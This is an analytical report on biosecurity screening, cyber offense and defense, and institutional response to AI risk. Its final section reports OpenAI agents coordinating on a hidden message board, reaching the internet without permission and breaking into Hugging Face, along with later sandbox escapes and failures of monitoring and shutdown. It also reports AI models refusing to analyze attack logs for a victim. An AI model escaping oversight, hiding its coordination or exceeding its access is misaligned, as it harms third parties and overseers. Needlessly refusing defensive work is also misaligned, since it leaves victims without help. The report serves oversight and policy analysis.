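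NTI, which wants Congress to go further, notes that the rules do not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with only private customers therefore has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap. A later administration could revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on money that Congress may not provide.

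*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, quotes several American experts on the new US policy regulating synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but finds some of its wording too vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many synthesizers already in use, since the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace them. She also notes that scientists can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA.

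*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares American policy with initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins argues that if the United States made screening a condition for selling there, foreign suppliers might adopt it without a treaty.

The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would be detected about 72 percent of the time. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid detection, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep that information hard to find. Reporting orders to the FBI matters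 too, because it may stop an attacker who, if merely refused, could try another supplier.

Even those goals may not be enough. Monrad and colleagues warn that advances in laboratory methods and AI agents have made current screening insufficient on its own, and they say they would shift their funding elsewhere if screening became much less reliable. But screening software can also improve quickly. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins had escaped widely used screening programs. After an update, the programs caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. Getting every supplier to install such updates is probably harder than developing them.

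### Outbreak detection

If prevention fails, the next question is how many people are infected before anyone notices. Suppose an outbreak begins with 10 people and doubles every five days. It reaches 640 people after 30 days, when health workers might still be able to trace their contacts, and about 41,000 after 60 days.

American officials rely mostly on doctors and laboratories to report unusual cases, although states' reporting to the federal government is largely voluntary. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also supports wastewater monitoring, which by the mid-2020s covered communities with roughly 150 million people. Most of these tests check for specific known pathogens. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal an unknown one, but it costs more and is less sensitive. A separate program, BioWatch, samples the air in more than 30 metropolitan areas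 for a short list of agents. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2015 that officials lacked reliable information about how well BioWatch could detect an attack.

When COVID-19 reached the United States, the CDC's first diagnostic kits were faulty, and for much of February 2020 the country could test few people while the virus was spreading. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses the pandemic as a stress test to diagnose failures in biological monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the country's biosecurity system "structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats".

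Laboratories can expand this layer without a scientific breakthrough by sequencing samples they already collect. Funding has been less dependable, and for fiscal year 2026 the White House proposed cutting the wastewater program from about $125 million a year to about $25 million. The United States also left the World Health Organization in January 2026, which may make it harder to learn early about outbreaks abroad.

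### Medical countermeasures and hospitals

Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December. This was the fastest vaccine development in history. Governments and vaccine funders have since set a goal of developing a vaccine within 100 days in the next pandemic. But in 100 days, an uncontrolled outbreak that doubled every five days would grow from 10 people to about 10 million. Even if a vaccine met that goal, masks, testing and other measures would have to slow the spread first.

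Coverage is best for a few diseases that governments have long feared, such as smallpox, for which the United States holds enough vaccine for its whole population. But stockpiled doses can be unavailable when they are needed. When mpox, a related disease, spread in 2022, the country had only about 2,400 usable doses of its newer and safer vaccine on hand, and more than 300,000 that it owned were in Denmark. The government has also reduced its investment in mRNA, one of the fastest ways to make new vaccines. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

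Protective equipment needs no new research, but someone has to buy it before an outbreak. In early 2020 the national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion masks in a year.

Hospitals have little spare capacity because empty beds cost money. A CDC analysis of the pandemic's first year estimated that about 12,000 additional deaths would follow within two weeks when intensive care units nationwide were 75 percent full, and 80,000 if they went over capacity. The main federal program for hospital preparedness had a budget of $515 million in 2003 and, without adjusting for inflation, about $240 million two decades later, or about $40,000 per hospital. Money alone would not fix this layer, because nurses take years to train and the public has to be willing to follow health advice. A high score on the Global Health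 Security Index before 2020 did not guarantee that a country had enough trained nurses or a public willing to follow advice.

Overall, the defenses that act before an outbreak are improving, while those that act afterward have uncertain funding and take longer to build. This is a concern if the early defenses have known gaps.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

The nearest thing to a numerical net judgment comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025; summarized by the Forecasting Research Institute). The study surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 percent of the experts had a doctorate. The experts included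 faculty from leading laboratories, think tank researchers and people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity.

Each participant estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular ability by early 2026. They also estimated the risk with and without safeguards, assuming that AI had enabled 10 or 50 percent of non-experts to make influenza virus.

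| Scenario | Median expert estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade is about 3 percent if the annual risk is 0.3 percent, and about 14 percent if it is 1.5 percent. The superforecasters gave similar answers to the questions about AI abilities. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the increase from AI (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

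Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. On a simple reading, this means the risk had already risen fivefold without the forecasters knowing.

This reading is too simple, because the experts probably assumed that an AI able to answer virologists' questions would also help greatly in the laboratory. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 experts and superforecasters about the trial with novices. Before they learned the results, their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was 0.3 percent. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning that models had not helped novices complete the core tasks. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. Virologists had predicted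 the trial's results least accurately, though only 17 took part.

The 0.4 percent estimate describes what experts thought a stronger defense could achieve, not the current risk. It assumes that all frontier models are closed, that developers protect them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and that major economies legally require suppliers to screen orders and customers. But in late 2026, anyone can get capable open-weight models, and the new American policy covers only buyers with federal funding.

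Both surveys have serious limits. No epidemic of this kind has been shown to be deliberate, so there is no record to check a forecast of 0.3 percent against. Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. That survey's figures cover more than deliberate attacks, because it counted laboratory accidents as human-caused and included epidemics that did $1 trillion in damage. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity may worry about the subject more than other biologists do. The safeguards in the table all act before an outbreak, so the study does not show how much the risk would fall with faster detection or better hospitals.

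### Has AI already shifted the balance?

People who think it has can point to models that outscore virologists, to two leading developers that treat their own models as dangerous without safeguards, and to the gaps in DNA screening. They can add that the trial with novices used models from mid-2025, and that today's models are better at the computing tasks specialists used to do. The experts' fivefold increase is the most direct numerical support for this view, but it relies on a written test as a guide to practical ability.

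The opposing view is that practical barriers are still the main constraint. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), an early skeptical review, argued that research on the subject was immature and often speculative. It is out of date on what models know, but the later trial supported its caution about turning knowledge into harm. OpenAI's tests of biological design and the low feasibility scores in Anthropic's exercise also fit this view. So does history, since few groups have tried to cause mass deaths with biological weapons and most of those known to have tried failed.

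Much of the disagreement arises because people have different attackers in mind. For untrained individuals, the practical barriers were still strong in the best direct test. There is much less evidence about trained individuals and well-funded groups. These attackers already have some of the skill that novices lacked, and would gain most from help with planning and computing. There are far fewer of them, but each is more dangerous. AI has probably raised the risk they pose somewhat, though nobody has measured by how much. On balance, the yearly risk seems to remain low, though higher than it would be without AI, and the defenses do not seem strong enough to absorb a large further increase.

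Governments can act before settling how much AI adds to biological risk. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in both natural and deliberate epidemics. Stored respirators and early detection would too, so they are good investments even if AI adds almost nothing to the risk. DNA screening is harder to justify if the skeptics are right, because it does nothing against natural outbreaks, but it is relatively cheap.

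The most useful new measurement would be a repeat of the laboratory trial with current models, using harmless tasks and adding a second group of people with some scientific training. The institute's forecasters have said that their median estimate of the yearly risk would rise to 0.7 percent if 25 percent of novices succeeded with models and 5 percent without, and to 1.3 percent if half succeeded. They expect 7 percent to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030, so a result near 25 percent would be strong evidence that AI had shifted the balance. A large gain among trained participants alone would support the same conclusion for a smaller group of attackers.

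Measuring the defenses would help too. NIST's tests of suppliers could show how many dangerous orders still get through, and the reports of flagged orders could give the first systematic evidence of how often people try to place them. Unannounced exercises could measure how many days after the first simulated cases an alert goes out. Even a much more capable model might add little risk if suppliers caught nearly every test order and health departments noticed outbreaks within days. With weaker defenses, a modest improvement in the models could matter more than the novices' results suggest.

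## Cyber defense: AI-assisted attackers and the pace of repair

An assessor has more evidence in computer security than in biology, because attacks happen every day and both attackers and defenders already use AI. Much of the contest is about time, so the comparison can start with the life of a single software flaw.

A software flaw begins as a programmer's mistake and can go unnoticed for years. If a defender finds it, somebody has to check that it is real and report it privately to the company that makes the software or, if the code is open source, meaning anyone can read and reuse it, to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. The finder usually waits a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before publishing the details. The company or maintainers write a patch, and then every organization that runs the software has to install it. Attackers can exploit the flaw by finding it before defenders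 do or by striking before everyone has installed the patch.

### How long each step takes

| Step | Recent figure | Whom AI speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | More than 10,000 serious ones in about six weeks, by Anthropic and about 50 partners | Both sides |
| Checking and reporting them | About 2,100 of 26,000 findings reported after five months | Defenders, somewhat |
| Writing a patch | Two weeks on average for serious flaws | Software makers with staff to review the result |
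| Installing it | A median of 32 days for internet-facing devices | Few organizations so far |
| Exploiting a disclosed flaw | Days | Attackers |

The figure of 10,000 flaws comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the program that gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the slow part of security work used to be finding flaws and is now checking, reporting and patching them.

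The two-week average for patches, also Anthropic's, is probably too optimistic because it counts only finished repairs and so leaves out the slow ones. By May the company had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had patched 75. Suppose maintainers repair one flaw in seven in two weeks and take six months for each of the others. After six weeks, the average over finished repairs would be two weeks, but the true average would be more than five months.

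The installation figure comes from Verizon's 2025 review of data breaches and covers devices at the edge of a network, such as the gateways that remote staff use to log in. Organizations fully repaired only about 54 percent of the flaws in these devices over the year.

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported that the average time from patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in a 2025 assessment, which Assured (2025) quotes, that the time from disclosure to exploitation "has shrunk to days", and it expected AI to shorten this further. But most of the fall came before AI agents could do much of an attacker's work, so AI cannot have caused that part.

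These figures describe different flaws and different organizations, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough estimate of exposure. An organization that takes 32 days to install a patch is exposed for 27 days if attackers need five. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, exposure rises to 31 days, about 15 percent more. If the organization halves its own time instead, exposure falls to 11 days. Most defenders have far more time left to save at this step than attackers do. AI probably endangers a slow organization more by letting attackers try many more targets, which this estimate leaves out.

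### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt to give defenders a head start. Anthropic (2026) announced it on April 7 with founding partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The project's AI model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In June the company offered access to about 150 more organizations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By October the program had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), and Anthropic was giving more vetted security teams access to models with reduced safeguards.

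Repairs have been much slower, at least where outsiders can count them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. An early count in Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) listed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put the totals at 26,153 findings, 2,096 reports to maintainers and 202 fixes. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. By early November the totals were 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in about two months, and at that pace maintainers would need about 400 years to fix the rest.

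As of September, Anthropic had reported only about one in twelve of its findings to maintainers, who had fixed roughly one in ten of those. Most flaws were still waiting for someone to check them or pass them on, so hiring more programmers to write patches would relieve only part of the backlog.

Checking also takes maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, so they read more than two for every one they accepted. Anthropic says 94.2 percent of its findings are real. Both figures could be accurate, since curl is a single project and a real bug isn't always a security flaw. But VulnCheck questions how Anthropic counts the 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

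Other critics object to the secrecy. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) wrote in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic has a good reason to hide the details of unrepaired flaws, because attackers could use them, but a count of each partner's repairs would give attackers very little.

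The ledger almost certainly understates the program's benefits. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the November figures, points out that Microsoft or Cisco can find and patch flaws in its own software without the ledger recording it. Such flaws presumably account for much of the gap between the 129,000 verified flaws and the 37,966 ledger findings. Partners that own their code can also repair it without waiting for a volunteer. Glasswing may therefore have worked well for large companies and poorly for open-source projects, but nobody outside the companies can confirm that it worked well for them.

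The record of attacks also does not show whether the program is working. VulnCheck tracked 442 flaws whose published records credit Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of all flaws published this year, and identified two that attackers had exploited. The low number could mean that defenders repaired the dangerous flaws in time, or that few of the 442 would have interested an attacker.

Users remain exposed to every flaw in the ledger until someone repairs it, so the order of repair matters. Suppose attackers with a similar model will eventually find 500 of 37,000 flaws, and maintainers have time to fix 500. If maintainers choose at random, they will fix about seven of the flaws that attackers will find. If they can predict which flaws those are, they could fix most of them with the same work.

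Defenders who control a whole network can avoid some of these delays. The British government planned a four-week pilot, Project DROMOS, to search its own systems with frontier AI, then extended it after good results. The pilot found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The government has not said how many it has repaired.

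### The attack reports of autumn 2026

For much of 2026, defenders found and patched far more flaws than before. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in a single month. As late as November 3, Martin reported that experts had seen no corresponding rise in exploitation. On the same day, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

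Three weeks later the agency said the rise had begun. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", software built for authorized security testing that directs AI agents through the stages of an intrusion. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen the increase since September, and that attackers were running the frameworks on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency also found that none of the exploited weaknesses was new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

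This account is compatible with the earlier lack of a rise. Experts had been watching for attackers to exploit the many newly found flaws, but the autumn attacks exploited old weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs. An organization that had installed every patch from Project Glasswing could still have been breached by one of these attacks.

*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the same pattern. It says the frameworks let attackers move faster, reach more organizations and try a wider variety of routes, but do not change their techniques or the flaws they target. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure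 operators, but that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected.

On December 5 the FBI added that such campaigns had been under way worldwide since at least October, against government, law enforcement and several infrastructure sectors. In the title of its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), "super intelligence" just means AI. A Trump administration executive order requires the term, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI named no victims or culprits and gave no count.

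Businesses in Japan must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission, the national regulator. Its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) summarizes recent leaks through unauthorized access and gives monthly totals.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
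| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

According to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), the 16 days in October brought two-thirds as many reports as the 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. The leaks since April add up to about 260 million people, roughly twice Japan's population, because many people are counted in more than one leak. Financial and telecommunications companies report elsewhere, so the total may be higher.

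### What the counts can show

*Double Trouble* (2026), a Japanese analysis of these figures, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. The commission's table doesn't record whether attackers used AI, so it can't be used to calculate AI's share. A business and its contractor may also both report the same leak, so a break-in at one contractor that holds data for 200 clients could produce 201 reports. But even if half of October's reports were duplicates and none of September's were, the daily rate would still have risen about two and a half times. Something did change in October, although a count by date of report can't show when the attacks took place.

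Assessors also can't tell from a rise in breaches alone whether each attack has become more likely to succeed. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and 10 percent succeed. AI then lets them make 10,000 attempts a month, while better defenses cut the success rate to 5 percent. Monthly breaches rise from 100 to 500, even though each attempt is half as likely to succeed. The public is worse off, but an assessor who saw only the breaches might wrongly conclude that the defensive work had failed. To separate the effect of more attempts from the effect of better defenses, governments would have to collect data on failed attempts, which victims rarely report.

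It is also difficult to identify an attack as AI-assisted. According to the FBI, typical signs include very fast decisions and quick changes after a failed request, and some attackers left the name of their tool in the traffic. Investigators will catch careless attackers like these more easily than careful ones. The NCSC says current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, but warns that later ones may be stealthier. If they are, the official count of AI-assisted attacks could fall while the real number rises.

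The autumn reports are good evidence that attackers are reaching more of the organizations that neglected basic security. British and American officials drew this conclusion from separate incidents. The reports provide much less evidence about well-maintained networks, because failed attacks on them are rarely counted.

### Why attackers may gain first

CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that AI had mostly helped defenders until then but could start to favor attackers because of cost, speed and reliability. The most capable models need a lot of computing power, so defenders might not be able to afford to protect every system they own with them, while attackers can concentrate on a few. Speed matters most to governments planning a war. Sophisticated cyberattacks used to take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which may be one reason they played a modest part in Russia's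 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An AI system that carried out a whole attack alone would remove much of that delay.

The reliability argument is the strongest of these because it applies even to well-funded defenders. Suppose an AI agent makes the right decision 95 percent of the time. An attacker who uses it 100 times loses almost nothing from five failures, but a hospital that lets it make 100 changes to a live network could suffer five outages.

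*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarizes a similar case that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, made in September. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and automated systems learn well from clear signals. A defender often can't tell whether a change prevented anything. A bad patch can also cause the disruption it was supposed to prevent, so a person has to approve risky changes and answer for them. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarizing threat reports, and judging each further step partly by how easily people could reverse it.

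The slow repair of old systems adds to the attackers' lead. Horne blames organizations that keep computers running after the manufacturer has stopped supporting them, or put off upgrades to save money. AI can find weaknesses in such systems faster, but it cannot install a patch if nobody makes one.

### What defenders have that attackers lack

Security researcher Joshua Saxe makes the optimists' case in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, July 2026). He argues that defenders own the software under attack and can check it with AI before release. They also far outnumber attackers and together have far more of the processors that run AI models. A skilled team can already break into almost any organization, so Saxe thinks AI has more to offer defenders than attackers. He therefore wants companies to make their strongest models widely available, with monitoring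 to catch abuse.

The autumn attacks weaken parts of this argument. Saxe noted in July that the expected crisis had not arrived, but within months the agencies were reporting a rise. He also expected attackers to avoid closed models because developers watch for misuse, but the NCSC has since seen some attackers using illegal resellers to access them. And if skilled teams could already get in almost anywhere, the danger is that AI gives some of that ability to the many more people who lack their skill. But attackers' use of cheap open models supports his view that restrictions on closed ones have limited effect.

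Defenders benefit most from their numbers and computing power when they share results. If 1,000 companies all check the same popular program, they may all find the same flaws and leave less popular programs unchecked. A few technology firms also own most of the computing power.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Georgetown University researcher Lohn gathered a longer list of advantages from the literature, with nine arguments for each side, and considered how AI might affect them. The right-hand column below shows how evidence from 2026 bears on six of these eighteen arguments.

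| Advantage on Lohn's list | Who has it | Probable effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders determine the digital terrain | Defenders | Stronger where they can change their systems quickly |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defenders | Stronger for shared software; weaker where agents multiply each attacker's work |
| Attack takes time | Defenders | Weaker, since agents work faster |
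| Attackers need only one success | Attackers | Stronger, since extra attempts cost little |
| Defense requires reliability | Attackers | Little changed, since people must still approve risky repairs |
| Defense has more bureaucracy | Attackers | Stronger, since each day of delay now allows more attempts |

Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer about whether AI will help offense or defense. The NCSC's two positions fit that conclusion. It expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, but its annual report says the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. The report adds that defenders must invest to realize this advantage. Britain has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents, and £70 million to a center that will look for weaknesses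 in infrastructure and the wider economy.

### A cloud company, a hospital and an old plant

How much an organization can use these advantages depends on whether it can repair its own systems. The entries below describe typical cases.

| | Large cloud company | Hospital | Old industrial plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who repairs the software | Its own engineers | Mostly outside suppliers | Sometimes nobody, if the supplier has ended support |
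| When patches go in | Within hours or days, in stages | After tests, around patient care | At a planned shutdown, perhaps once a year |
| Best defensive use of AI | Finding flaws before release | Helping a small team sort alerts | Spotting unusual traffic around old machines |
| Probable balance | Defenders gain | Attackers gain until repairs speed up | Attackers gain unless the plant isolates its machines |

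Cloud companies have nearly everything on the optimists' list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were founding partners in Project Glasswing, and they can test a repair on a few machines, then extend it or undo it. Their main weakness is scale, because one flaw or bad update can affect thousands of customers, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024. AI probably already helps these companies defend themselves more than it helps most attackers, although a hostile government might still find a way in.

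A hospital can't always install a patch right away, because it runs scanners, pumps and record systems from many suppliers, and a change to one may disrupt another while patients depend on both. Microsoft released a patch 59 days before the WannaCry attack of May 2017, but the attack still disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 canceled appointments. A strong AI model would have found the unpatched computers quickly, but someone would still have had to test the patch, schedule the work and pay for it. A hospital will probably gain more from requiring a second proof of identity at login and hiring a few extra technicians than from access to a better model.

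Old industrial plants benefit least from faster patching. BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with Britain's signals intelligence agency, notes that many industrial control systems were designed without security in mind. Some plants have stayed safe mainly because attackers had easier or more profitable targets. Suppose 1,000 organizations have a permanent weakness, and attackers have time to exploit 20 of them a month, chosen at random. Each organization has about a 21 percent chance of being attacked in a year. If AI agents let the same attackers exploit 200 a month, the chance rises to about 93 percent, even though the weakness is the same.

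A plant that cannot patch can still cut its connections to the internet, which CISA recommends, and keep staff who know how to run the equipment by hand. Both measures work whether or not the attacker uses AI, and they cost less than replacing the machinery, though engineers lose remote access. The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. A plant that shuts down once a year has perhaps two chances to make larger repairs before then.

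The gap between these organizations may widen. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports an NCSC forecast that some organizations will keep pace with AI-enabled threats while a large proportion become more vulnerable. Early access to models has gone mainly to organizations that were already good at repair. Governments could do more to help the others by paying for technicians, supporting open-source maintainers and helping plants disconnect old equipment, even if these measures find no new flaws.

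## Institutions: whether governments and companies can notice a danger and act in time

Many of the organizations breached in autumn 2026 had weaknesses that ordinary good practice would have fixed. An assessor should therefore treat institutions as a defense in their own right, with measurable parts. To stop a danger, a government or company has to notice it, pass the information on, decide what to do, have the authority to do it, and act.

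| Step | Possible indicator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Time from the first sign to the first alert | Dangers that nobody ever notices don't count |
| Passing it on | Time from the alert to telling the people at risk | A quick first notice can leave out most of the facts |
| Deciding | Time to a decision; staff and budget for making it | Skilled staff may lack a key piece of information |
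| Authority | Legal power, or a named person who can stop the work | People may hesitate to use a power they have |
| Acting | Time from the decision to its effect; rehearsed plans | Rehearsals tend to cover failures that planners expect |

The total response time is the sum of the time each step takes, so speed at one step can't make up for a long delay at another. A company that takes 50 days to notice a danger and three days to do everything else would gain little from a faster shutdown.

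### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing suits these measurements because both companies published dates. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission. On July 5, after an outage, the company opened a security incident. Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand why the messages mattered. Within a week, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

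Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, then announced it on July 16. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

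OpenAI told Hugging Face about the intrusion ten days after it happened (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). It was unaware of the problem for about eight of those days and spent the other two tracing the activity and reporting it. A legal deadline for disclosure would have made little difference, since such deadlines normally start when a company learns of an incident. Noticing the problem earlier could have saved much more time, because at least seven weeks passed between the team's first observations and the alert. As with the Soviet bombers in the 1950s, the people making decisions lacked important information that somebody else had.

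Hugging Face also had trouble getting help. James reports that Anthropic's models refused to analyze the attack logs, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. Safeguards meant to stop attackers had hindered a victim during an emergency. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its program that gives defenders special access.

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models had done (OpenAI, 2026). The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behavior, and a safety committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the investigation. The reports came out on August 26, five weeks after the disclosure. METR and Redwood published their own findings, but OpenAI wrote the main technical account of its failure.

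OpenAI found that it already had monitors that could have caught the agents, but it hadn't run them on these tests. The monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

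The early disclosures were also incomplete. In late July OpenAI described a few other cases in which its models had used exposed credentials. By late September it had acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Measuring only the time to the first announcement would have given OpenAI too much credit.

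### What OpenAI changed, and what happened in September

OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also wrote clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Under the new procedures, monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, as Fortune (2026) reports. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the work.

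The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so a competitor that skips it can train more cheaply. If monitors send 100 false alerts a week and staff can't clear 2 percent of them within 30 minutes, false alarms would also stop work twice a week. Managers would then have a reason to make the monitors less sensitive, which would weaken the rule without changing its wording.

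On September 20, soon after the new procedures took effect, an agent again reached the internet from a test that was supposed to have no access. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI stopped its most capable models and disclosed the incident five days later. This second pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

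OpenAI had become much better at noticing danger, and this time the failure came at the last step, stopping the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system meant to fix that by halting a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If the system had been working in September, and staff had used their full 30 minutes to decide, the run would have ended about 46 minutes after the agent got out instead of about 165. Most of those 46 minutes would have gone to noticing and deciding. OpenAI wants shutdowns for severe problems to eventually be fully automatic, which would remove the wait for a human decision but could let a false alarm stop important work.

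The company may still be missing incidents. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research group, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. The monitors also depend on models writing down what they are doing. In July, the agents often described their plans openly, but researchers have found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real aims. A future incident could therefore be harder to detect.

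### What the government testing institutes can do

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both test frontier models. AISI is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in fiscal year 2024.

Both institutes have had good access to models when developers cooperated. AISI has tested models before release and with safeguards switched off, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models. But neither government gave its institute the legal power to demand a model, inspect a company's records or stop a training run. The institutes can notice a danger and report it to officials, but they depend on others to act.

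Tests before release would probably have missed the July incident, because the model mainly responsible was for internal research and OpenAI never planned to release it.

The European Union has more legal power. Since August 2026 it has been able to order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). But withdrawal does nothing about a model that was never on the market. Europe's rules may not cover the internal model at all (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

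California's Senate Bill 53 has a similar gap. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes a death or an injury. The July incident caused neither, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under that part of the law.

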